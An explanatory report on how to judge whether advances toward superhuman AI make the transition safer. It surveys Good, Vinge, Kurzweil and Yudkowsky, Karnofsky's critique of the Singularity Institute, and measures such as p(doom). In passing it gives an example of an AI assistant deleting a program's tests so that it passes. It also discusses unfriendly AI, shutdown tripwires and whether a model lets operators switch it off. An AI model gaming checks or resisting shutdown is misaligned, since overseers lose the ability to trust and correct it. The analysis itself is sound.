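# Measuring whether progress toward the Singularity makes the transition safer

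## What is the Singularity, and what would make it a good one?

The technological Singularity is the expected creation of intelligence greater than any human's, together with the rapid change that many writers think would follow. Most discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though the greater intelligence could also be a computer network or a person with an enhanced brain. People who expect a Singularity disagree about when it will come, how abruptly, and whether humanity would survive it. Forecasters have many ways of estimating its date and pace, but those estimates don't show whether a particular advance, such as a faster chip or a new law, makes a good outcome more likely.

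### The senses of the word

The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

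In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks this argument into premises that can be disputed separately. Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention. "Before long" may mean centuries and "soon after" may mean decades, so this claim is more cautious than Good's. It still assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, and Chalmers grants that a critic might reject that assumption.

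A second idea, the "speed explosion", often accompanies the first. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and that machines equal to humans take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule that out, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so speed could increase a great deal before the process has to stop. A speed explosion could happen without any gain in intelligence, and vice versa.

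The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "Singularity" into the discussion, using it to describe a limit on foresight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded", and observes that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030.

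In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, online at the Kurzweil Library), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. To show how exponential growth surprises people, he tells of a pond owner who leaves for a few weeks when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. Seven doublings later (a 128-fold increase), they cover all of it and the fish are dead. He calls the Singularity itself "neither utopian nor dystopian".

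These ideas contradict each other only in their bold forms, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. A forecast that extends today's smooth hardware curves to 2099 contradicts Vinge, because it covers a period that he said nobody could foresee. It also contradicts Good's followers, who expect the curve to bend sharply upward once machines do the research. Their bold claim is that each improvement in intelligence would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were below one, the process would die out. At an average of one half, for example, a single improvement would lead to a total of two, including the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + …).

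Vinge's horizon makes safety hard to measure, because if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know whether an advance made today improves that world. Yudkowsky illustrates this bold claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still be fairly sure that Deep Blue will win, because its programmers built it to win. Knowing a machine's goal can therefore be enough to foresee roughly how things will end. Vinge also thought people could influence the outcome. He compared them to people standing above an avalanche that has not yet started, who can choose the initial conditions, though it may be unclear which nudge is the right one.

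The simplest definition of the Singularity is compatible with all these theories. The futurist website Explaining the Future quotes the Singularity Institute's version, "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Vinge also considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches. This report uses the word in that sense from here on, without assuming any particular curve of progress or outcome.

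By December 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July that the Singularity was under way. Some researchers reject the idea of a Singularity. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins has argued that a self-improving computer would only reach the limits on computer size and speed a little sooner. Others regard AI as an important but ordinary technology.

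### A positive Singularity

Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once machines design better machines, the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He set the same condition in 1965, when he said that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

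Later writers called the good outcome a "positive Singularity". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length from a 2004 essay in which the novelist David Brin described both outcomes. In his positive version, ordinary people get every opportunity to share in spectacular advances and to improve themselves dramatically, but nothing is compulsory, and society does not stray too far from its core values of decency. In his negative version, technology also takes off, but in ways that people today would find unpalatable or loathsome. The Singularity Institute aimed to work out how the consequences could be "good rather than bad". It declined to predict which they would be, arguing that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

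The phrase covers two separate hopes. One is to avoid an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The extermination by machines that Good described is the obvious example. The definition also includes disasters that leave people alive, such as a worldwide tyranny that uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow.

The other hope is to use the future well once humanity has one. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits. *Engineering Utopia*, on the website Intelligence Explosion, adds that a good future could exceed anything people can picture, much as cave dwellers watching birds could not have pictured millions of people crossing the world by jet. A civilisation might survive superhuman machines and still lose most of these benefits by sharing them badly or by mistreating new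 kinds of minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years, people would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, including who may claim resources in space and what humans owe to digital beings that deserve moral consideration.

An advance can help with one hope and hurt the other. For example, a government could ban advanced computing everywhere and enforce the ban with total surveillance. This would nearly eliminate the danger from machines, but also the prospect of curing every disease. If the surveillance never ended, the safeguard might itself be an existential catastrophe in the second sense. A count of the ways machines could kill people would show the reduced danger but miss these harms.

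The second hope is also much harder to measure, because people disagree about what would fulfil it. Kurzweil looks forward to a time when no distinction remains between human and machine, but acknowledges that many commentators think something vital would be lost. Near the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge imagined the best case, in which humans become their own successors, those who prefer not to change are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. Even this troubled him, because a mind that lives for thousands of years has to grow or end up repeating itself like a tape loop, and once it has grown enough it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He ended by doubting that familiar ideas of good and evil apply to such a world. Extinction raises no comparable puzzle, which is reason enough to judge progress on the two hopes separately.

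### What a machine can do, and what it tries to do

Capability is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it done. A computer's victory over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was a gain in capability. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests instead, the assistant has shown some capability but poor alignment.

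Good's proviso about docility was a condition on alignment, and his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't show that the condition will hold. Vinge suspected that competition would work against it, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and rivals would prefer to build the more dangerous kind. This prediction about engineering and markets could be wrong. If safe machines were also more useful, the same competition would favour them.

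### Risks of waiting and risks of crossing

Existential risks differ in how they depend on time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction between state and step risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are the standard example. Unless someone learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. If the yearly chance is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one strike in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. For example, a yearly risk of one in a thousand, which is far above the real risk from a civilisation-ending asteroid, comes to about 9.5 percent over a century.

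A transition risk, or step risk, comes from the change itself. It begins only when the change begins, and its total size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. Perhaps the clearest example is the creation of superhuman AI. If the first such machines have the wrong aims, humanity may not get a second chance, whether the transition took two years or twenty. The pace of progress therefore affects each kind of risk differently.

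The entry also argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, while human-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be transition risks. This reasoning is rough, since nuclear arsenals are human-made but pose a state risk, which continues for as long as the weapons are ready for use.

### Near, fast and safe

How near the Singularity is, how fast it is approaching and whether it is becoming safer are three different questions. The answer to the first is a date. Chalmers lists several predictions: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a Singularity by 2021 (a forecast he later dropped), and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The answer to the second is a rate, such as Kurzweil's doubling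 every ten years. Two people can agree on the rate but differ by decades on the date because they disagree about how much progress is still needed.

From the start, writers have merged these questions with the third. Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." If that were right, every step towards building one would also be a step towards safety. But this is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence, and it is in tension with Good's earlier remark that the same machines might exterminate everyone.

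Extending the trend in computing power can at best predict when the Singularity will arrive and how fast, not whether it will be safe. Transpolitica describes a popular forecast of this kind, which estimates the computing power of a human brain, counts the transistors in the processor of a $1,000 computer, and extends the rising trend until it reaches the combined power of all human brains around 2045. The method has well-known faults as a way of finding the date, because miniaturisation has slowed and progress depends on software, where breakthroughs follow no smooth curve. But even a perfect version would give the same forecast for two worlds with identical chips if engineers in only one of them had learned to build the docile machine of Good's proviso. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, have the same limitation. Two systems can earn equal marks on a mathematics exam even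 if only one of them would let its operators switch it off.

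## How did early transhumanists and AI-risk writers track progress?

The first people to follow progress towards the Singularity were mostly transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. In the 1990s they generally looked for signs of speed, such as faster processors and faster economic growth. Over the next fifteen years, writers who worried about AI came to ask instead whether the first superhuman mind would have good aims. They never found an indicator of this that was as easy to measure as processor speed.

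### Growth curves and the Extropians

Kurzweil's measure was the rate of progress itself, which he thinks doubles every decade. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, applies it to the warnings of Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted humanity to give up some dangerous technologies. A Nobel laureate had dismissed the warnings on the ground that self-replicating machines built at the molecular scale were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a century was about right at the current rate of progress, but that a century's worth would take only 25 calendar years. The sum works if each decade counts at the rate reached by its end: 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and the remaining 40 in half of the third. (If the rate rose smoothly instead, the same work would take about 30 years.)

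Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy, but his curve made Joy's worry more urgent, because a general acceleration in technology brings dangerous machines sooner as well as useful ones.

In September 1998 the Extropians, a transhumanist group with an email list, spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea of the Singularity. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks what "progress" means in the claim that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He saw two problems with the claim if progress means growth in the world's economic output. First, growth sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years until about a century before he wrote, although the processors doing the work were human brains, which ran no faster. Second, computers became far faster over the following century, but the growth rate changed little.

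Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that the world might not yet have enough computing power for it to matter. He suggested comparing the total computing power of all computers with that of all human brains. On the trends of the time, computers would make up most of the combined total within a few decades, and if their software were as good as human thinking, problem-solving ability might then grow as fast as the hardware. Hanson answered that this would mean a doubling about every two years, which might still be too slow for what Vinge had in mind. Damien Sullivan thought much of the expected change had already happened, since companies routinely build things that no single person can fully understand, such as a Boeing 747.

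Finney also came closest to asking whether fast change would be safe. He suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. He called this "social shear" and remarked that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson didn't think this was new, because ideas had always come faster than the world could use them. Neither suggested how to measure the strain.

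When Vinge joined the discussion, he sorted the possible futures by speed into no Singularity, a hard (sudden) takeoff and a soft (gradual) one. He then ranked specific scenarios by how likely they were, not by how good they would be. The most likely, in his view, was a very hard takeoff from a finely distributed network of computers, followed by no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. Tied for third were the enhancement of human intelligence and "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a single organism. Hanson gave up trying to get a more precise claim from him, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

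Andrew Davison's "Singularity Indicators" is a similar list. It records signs that the Singularity is near and leaves open whether it will be good or bad.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky disliked the curves for another reason, which was that he objected to defining the Singularity by the pace of change and by rising graphs of processing power. His objection appeared in a letter that the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed in 2000, and he reposted the letter in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He had also written a plan for bringing the Singularity about, which he announced on an email list on 1 January 2000, with 2010 as the target date.

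In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) aimed to change the future rather than predict it. The goal was a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent. The threat was nanotechnology, machines that could build things, including weapons, molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step, and failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System. He counted a war that killed billions as at least a partial failure.

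Yudkowsky's route had fourteen stages, starting with a new programming language called Flare and ending with "Transcendence". Volunteers would develop the core of the AI in the open, as they had developed Linux. The first products would be modest tools that helped programmers find faults in their code. Information technology made up half of capital spending in the United States, so he expected businesses to pay for anything that made software cheaper, and an industry to grow up around the AI and improve it. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the project alive for three years. He was right that programming would suit AI well, but an industry built on AI programming arrived some two decades later and cost vastly more.

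To decide what was urgent, Yudkowsky gave each technology a date in "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity". This was when the technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and nobody intervened. Each date also assumed that none of the other technologies had arrived, because nanotechnology, for example, would make uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) much easier.

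He first put nanotechnology at 2012, with a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95 percent chance between 2002 and 2020. After news of technical breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He acknowledged that these were guesses, and the AI date had an especially thin basis. In *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) had explained that AI researchers would need until 2020 "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he wasn't running things, and that he would like to have it done by 2005.

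Yudkowsky based his strategy on the gaps between the dates. He expected that, without intervention, AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology, too late to protect against its dangers. Someone therefore had to make AI arrive at least ten years sooner. He thought this was possible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He ruled out uploading because it would have had to arrive thirty years sooner and was harder to accelerate. He set the target for AI at 2010, but preferred 2005 because nanotechnology might come early.

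Under this measure, almost anything that brought AI forward counted as progress in practice. Yudkowsky included a short expected-value calculation for comparing actions, but said he had never used it. He saw regulation as a threat and wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade it. He also warned them against getting drawn into social and political problems. He wrote of the Singularity, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all", and said that people who would have preferred uploading should not obstruct AI, because a fight between the two camps would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

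He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. Nanotechnology would soon yield enormously powerful computers, whose speed might compensate for the limited intelligence of a crude seed AI designed in advance. The dangerous period would then last little longer than the time between the first nanotechnology and the first computers built with it. If that plan failed, people might try to enhance a human brain quickly. After a nuclear war, survivors, perhaps in Australia, would need stored records of AI research so that the next attempt could go better.

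### How the dates fared

Several of the dates have now passed. The table compares them with the state of each technology in December 2026.

| Technology | CRNS date given in 2000 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology able to build and wage war at the molecular scale | 2010 or earlier | Not achieved |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | Not achieved |
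| AI | 2020 | Superhuman at some tasks, still weaker than people at others |
| Devices joining brain and computer to raise intelligence | 2020 | Not achieved |
| Contributions from people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 | Not achieved |
| Uploading | 2040 | Not achieved |

Nobody built a seed AI by 2005 or 2010, so the project missed its target. Nanotechnology also failed to arrive within the range of years to which Yudkowsky had given a 95 percent chance. His date for AI, which he had based on a joke, was much more accurate. These dates are hard to score strictly because each assumed that the pace of 2000 would continue, but the order of the first two was clearly wrong.

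The order of events mattered more than the dates because the case for hurrying depended entirely on the ten-year gap. If the project had succeeded in 2010, it would have given a self-improving program control of the future to escape weapons that still don't exist. Yudkowsky had admitted that he found it hard to picture how the nanotechnological disaster would happen, or what the technology could do at each stage. Given that uncertainty, he should have treated the deadline as less firm and been more selective about the kind of Singularity he was racing towards.

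### When Friendly AI became the goal

By April 2001, the plan carried a note saying that much of it had become obsolete after the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The Institute expected a small private team to build the seed AI, without an industry or open development. The method had changed, but the goal was still to build the seed AI soon.

Yudkowsky's larger change of view concerned the character of the mind. In the plan, he had doubted that it makes much difference whether a grown-up mind started out as a baby human or a baby AI. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he turned to whether the new mind would benefit the world. "Friendly AI" became the name for AI designed to be reliably beneficial. The book's table of contents marks the policy of relinquishment with a minus and "selective support", which means favouring projects that attend to Friendliness, with a plus. These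 marks are judgements rather than measurements, but they do address whether a policy helps, which a CRNS date does not.

Yudkowsky later described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". By then he was arguing that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives, so the goals of the first self-improving mind might determine the future of all intelligence that began on Earth. If so, building AI early with the wrong goals gives no extra time to correct them.

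This partly reversed how progress was judged. In 2000 a breakthrough by a rival AI laboratory would have been good news, because it helped AI arrive before nanotechnology. Once the danger was an AI with the wrong aims, the same breakthrough could be very bad news. The outcome now depended on whether anyone would know how to build a Friendly AI before someone could build an unfriendly one. People could still roughly estimate when an unfriendly AI would become possible, but not when they would know how to build a Friendly one, because nobody knew what a finished theory of Friendliness would look like or how much of it was missing.

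### Clocks, money and hours

In 2009 a reader of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky helped found, asked him to imagine being in charge of a "Funsday Clock" that showed the time left until a positive Singularity. The reader wanted to know what time it would show and whether anything had moved the hands recently. The name played on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to warn of global catastrophe. One commenter guessed a few minutes to midnight, since that is what such clocks usually show. Another called such clocks marketing rather than futurism, and pointed out that the *Bulletin* is better known for its clock than for anything else it does.

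A third reader more usefully suggested using one clock for both outcomes, since a negative Singularity might rule out a positive one. The hand would pass midnight if things went badly and noon if they went well. This would at least separate whether things were going well from how near the Singularity was. But the readers didn't settle what evidence should move the hand, so its position would only reflect the opinion of whoever set it.

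A later exchange on the same site was about the Singularity Institute's own work. A participant speaking for the Institute invited potential donors to visit and ask about its budget, and agreed that it could use progress metrics more. Another participant asked how anyone could measure progress on a problem where discovering a mistake and throwing away much of the work is likely to be an important part of the task. Someone suggested copying GiveWell, which evaluates charities and publishes reviews of its own performance. The reply was that GiveWell's work is much easier to measure. The Institute could count inputs such as money raised and hours worked, but it was hard to tell whether an output such as a new piece of theory brought it any closer to its goal. Evaluating its work might therefore depend more on logic than on measurement.

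That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it gives a donor little to check. GiveWell (2010) thought AI could bring enormous risks and enormous benefits, but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors to do good. The same problem came up in a published exchange between Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Institute, and GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). They discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour strayed from what people expected. Tallinn conceded that the value of such a tool was hard to assess at the time, because nobody knew how much would change before it was needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

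The Singularity Institute pointed to the public attention it received. The opening letter of its *Strategic Plan* (2011) mentions a yearly conference with about 1,000 attendees and coverage in *TIME*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*. Attendance and coverage show that people were listening, but they don't show whether those people went on to make AI safer or more dangerous.

### Karnofsky's critique

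In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long assessment of the Institute on LessWrong (Karnofsky 2012). He found "no clear metrics or goals" that it was committing to be measured by, apart from basic tasks such as designing a new website and vague ones such as publishing more papers. He thought charities often fail because they lack the feedback that businesses get from customers, and that the Institute was doing little to create any, though it could have sought endorsements from impressive people or developed harmless inventions that outsiders would recognise as achievements. He also mentioned a theft of $118,803 in 2009, which was 22 percent of that year's budget.

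Most of these tests concern competence. Karnofsky's more serious charge was that even a competent Institute might do harm, and he gave three reasons to doubt the value of its work.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the Institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, and that the Institute then switched the AI on. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent. He quoted Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, who had compared the problem to cryptography, where experts still find that systems they had proved secure are insecure because the proof contains an error or starts from the wrong definition of security. Cryptographers have had decades to learn from such errors, whereas the builders of an all-powerful machine would be risking the world on an untested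 theory.

Next, Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent works out the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent AI could run as a tool, that this would be much safer, and that people could use it in experiments to develop a safe agent. The Institute seemed to assume that any advanced AI would be an agent, and its theory was about giving agents the right goals. By encouraging people to build agents, he argued, the Institute would be promoting the more dangerous approach.

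Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario was too specific. Less general AI might change the world so much that earlier work on Friendliness became useless, or the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals might make little sense. He gave this kind of irrelevance a probability of over 90 percent as well. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, but that if it did, it would increase the risk.

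Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted that each complaint was either correct or one the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He was most convincing on management. The Institute had won judgments against the two former employees who took the money, had several people checking its accounts, and had adopted a strategic plan. On feedback he agreed in principle, but noted that a thirty-year forecast can't give quick results and that commercial inventions would distract from the mission. He could have pressed harder on another weakness in Karnofsky's proposed tests. A profitable AI invention would prove the Institute's talent, but it might also speed up the technology the Institute feared.

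Whether the Institute's work did good or harm depended on what would happen without it, and the two sides disagreed about that. Muehlhauser granted that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but argued that not trying was worse, because an AI built without such care would almost certainly be unfriendly. Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he called them "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". As Muehlhauser summarised it, such a planner and an agent would be similar inside. Both would need a model of the world and a way of finding the user within it, and a mistake in either could be deadly. Both would therefore need the same specialists, who can read the mathematics of an AI design and see what it would do in reality. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools,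 the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

Karnofsky had anticipated the last point. He argued that a team reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the danger from racing called for security against such teams, not more theory. Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, since companies did go on to build and sell AI agents, but this doesn't show that the Institute's work reduced the danger. That depends on whether the Institute made AI builders more careful or merely more interested in building AI, and neither side had evidence on this.

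### "Medium probability of success"

In 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and shifted towards mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a meeting with Karnofsky that October, shows what MIRI's progress looked like in practice. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. The researcher Paul Christiano was developing mathematics about probability and logic that had come out of a workshop the previous November. Outsiders could check whether such work was correct, but it was as hard as before to tell whether it made anyone safer.

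Yudkowsky had argued several times that MIRI had a medium probability of success. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a LessWrong reader asked where that estimate came from and what would count as success. Yudkowsky replied that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, but he would also be content if others used MIRI's work after it had closed, or if later historians judged that it had mattered. He was optimistic mainly because hardly anyone was working on the problem, so extra effort could make more difference than it would in a crowded field.

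A sceptic answered that neglect of a problem makes progress on it likely but doesn't make success likely. The sceptic argued that MIRI had only one chance to get its problem right and was racing against researchers with an easier one, since they could build an AI without making it Friendly. Getting 80 percent of the way would be worth nothing if the others finished first. Yet the sceptic also estimated that, if humanity did reach a good future, the chance that MIRI would turn out to have been valuable was more than 10 percent and perhaps 50 percent.

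These are different quantities. Suppose humanity has a one in five chance of a good future, and that in half of those futures it would have failed without MIRI. MIRI would then have raised the chance of a good future by 10 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), which would be astonishing for a small charity. One of MIRI's own research fellows agreed, and proposed judging it by comparing the risk in the actual world with the risk in a world where MIRI had never existed. The fellow thought MIRI had reduced the risk of existential catastrophe by that measure, but by less than 10 percentage points.

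The fellow gave several reasons for the lower figure. Large parts of the AI profession would probably start working on safety as the danger became visible. AI systems that were not yet far more capable than people could also do much of the work. If between 10 and 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, then a few hundred AI systems of roughly human ability, each running 1,200 times as fast, could solve it in under a month (50 years divided by 1,200 is about 15 days). Wei Dai doubted this. He thought much of the problem was philosophical, and that AI systems might become good at technical work, including making AI more powerful, well before they became good at philosophy. In that case, their help would speed up the development of dangerous AI more than the work on making it safe.

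A small effect could still justify the money. The fellow pointed out that governments had spent more than $100 million on tracking asteroids, to guard against a disaster with odds of about one in 100 million a year. At that exchange rate, a 10 percent reduction in existential risk would be worth trillions of dollars, so a charity didn't need a medium probability of success to deserve support. This argument assumes that the effect is positive, however, and another participant doubted even that. Research on Friendly AI might bring powerful AI closer, or in its later stages produce an unfriendly one by accident. If so, nobody could defend the work by multiplying a small chance of success by an enormous benefit without also counting the chance of making things worse. (The participants also disagreed about whether faster economic growth would help.)

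Yudkowsky found it tiresome to be asked for his probability of success. He said he did not know how to estimate it, and that people could work it out once he had succeeded. He also thought that sceptics would have dismissed several things he had already done, such as writing a very popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that drew talented mathematicians to the cause. His critic replied that a track record has to include failures, and listed some, including the Flare programming language and the attempt to build an AI before the nanotechnology wars began.

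## What would a correct measure have to compare?

A correct measure would compare humanity's prospects after an advance with what they would have been without it. This difference is the advance's counterfactual effect, and the advance makes the transition safer if the effect is positive. The same comparison works for any advance, whether a faster chip, a treaty or a new piece of theory. The MIRI research fellow who wanted to compare the actual world with a world without MIRI was right to look for this kind of difference.

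### Adding up the futures

Nobody knows which future will follow in either case, so the comparison has to be between two sets of probabilities. For each possible future, take its probability with the advance, subtract its probability without the advance, and multiply the result by the value of that future. The sum over all possible futures is the effect of the advance:

effect = Σ (*p*′ − *p*) × *v*

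Here *p*′ is the probability of a future if the advance happens, *p* is its probability if the advance doesn't happen, and *v* is how good that future would be, with negative values for bad futures. The sign of an advance is whether the total is positive or negative. Since the probabilities add up to 100 percent in both cases, one future can become more likely only if others become less likely.

Yudkowsky reasoned this way in an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, where he called the skill of choosing between futures "navigation". What matters, he wrote, is how far an action shifts the probabilities, not how high they were to begin with, and the importance of a shift depends on the difference in value between the futures. His example compares two actions:

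| Future | Action 1 | Action 2 | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanowar (war with nanotechnological weapons) | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Singularity | 50% | 45% | −5 |
| Anything else | 20% | 35% | +15 |

Suppose the Singularity is worth *S*, nanowar is worth −*N*, and everything else is worth zero. Action 1 is then worth 0.50*S* − 0.30*N*, and action 2 is worth 0.45*S* − 0.20*N*. Action 2 is better if 0.10*N* is greater than 0.05*S*, that is, if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good.

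The result depends heavily on which outcome is scored as zero. Yudkowsky believed that life as people know it could not last, and that it would end either in self-destruction or in the invention of better minds. If so, "anything else" is only a delay, and its value depends on how the delay ends. Suppose final destruction scores 0, a Singularity scores 1, and *q* is the chance that a delayed world eventually reaches a Singularity. Action 1 is then worth 0.50 + 0.20*q* and action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35*q*, so action 2 is better whenever *q* is above one third. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's premise therefore needs to forecast what happens after a delay, but doesn't need to decide how bad a nanowar would be.

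Yudkowsky thought estimates within a factor of ten were enough when one action was far better than the other. If the advice was weak, or would change with small changes in the assumptions, he held that "navigation is the wrong skill for making the decision". His example can become a close call. If action 2 reduced the chance of nanowar only to 25 percent, it would be the better choice only if nanowar were at least as bad as the Singularity is good. Nobody could estimate the chance of such a war to within five points, so a person who thinks nanowar is about as bad as the Singularity is good should decide some other way.

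### Why a falling p(doom) is not progress

Many people use a simpler number, p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A careful person's estimate already accounts for the safety work they expect, so they should expect no change in it on average. If their p(doom) falls from 20 to 15 percent in a year, that doesn't by itself show that the year's safety work reduced the risk by five percentage points.

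Yudkowsky derived this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let *H* be the catastrophe and *E* a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* given not-*E*) × P(not-*E*)

The right-hand side is the average of the two estimates the person might hold after looking, weighted by the chance of each. This average has to equal the person's current estimate, so anyone who expects to be less worried next year, on average, should already be less worried today.

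The same balance holds when the evidence could come out in more than two ways. In an example from *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), an analyst plans to run two trials with an unknown success rate, and starts with an average guess of one half for that rate. On the analyst's assumptions, the chances of zero, one and two successes are 30, 40 and 30 percent. The guess would then become one third, one half or two thirds, respectively. The average of these guesses, weighted by their chances, is again one half.

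The direction of the next change can still be predictable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagined someone who was 80 percent sure that GPT-6, then a future model, would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of doom at 50 percent if it was and 10 percent if it wasn't, or 42 percent overall (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). They will probably become more worried, by 8 points, but there is a one in five chance that they will become less worried, by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

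So a shift in p(doom) reflects new information, which may be about something that was true all along. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 percent chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 percent. One mile ahead, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. If the passengers see no sign there, the risk they should assign rises to 10 percent, although the river hasn't changed.

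Real progress, on the other hand, may hardly move the number if people saw it coming. Suppose that a treaty on AI would cut the risk from 30 to 10 percent. If everyone is 90 percent sure that governments will sign it, the estimate beforehand is 12 percent, and the signing lowers it by only 2 points. If the treaty seemed to have only a 10 percent chance, the estimate beforehand is 28 percent and the signing lowers it by 18 points. The treaty has the same effect in both cases. (Even the 20-point gap may not all be due to the treaty, because governments that already trust each other are more likely to sign one, and the trust itself might prevent a disaster.)

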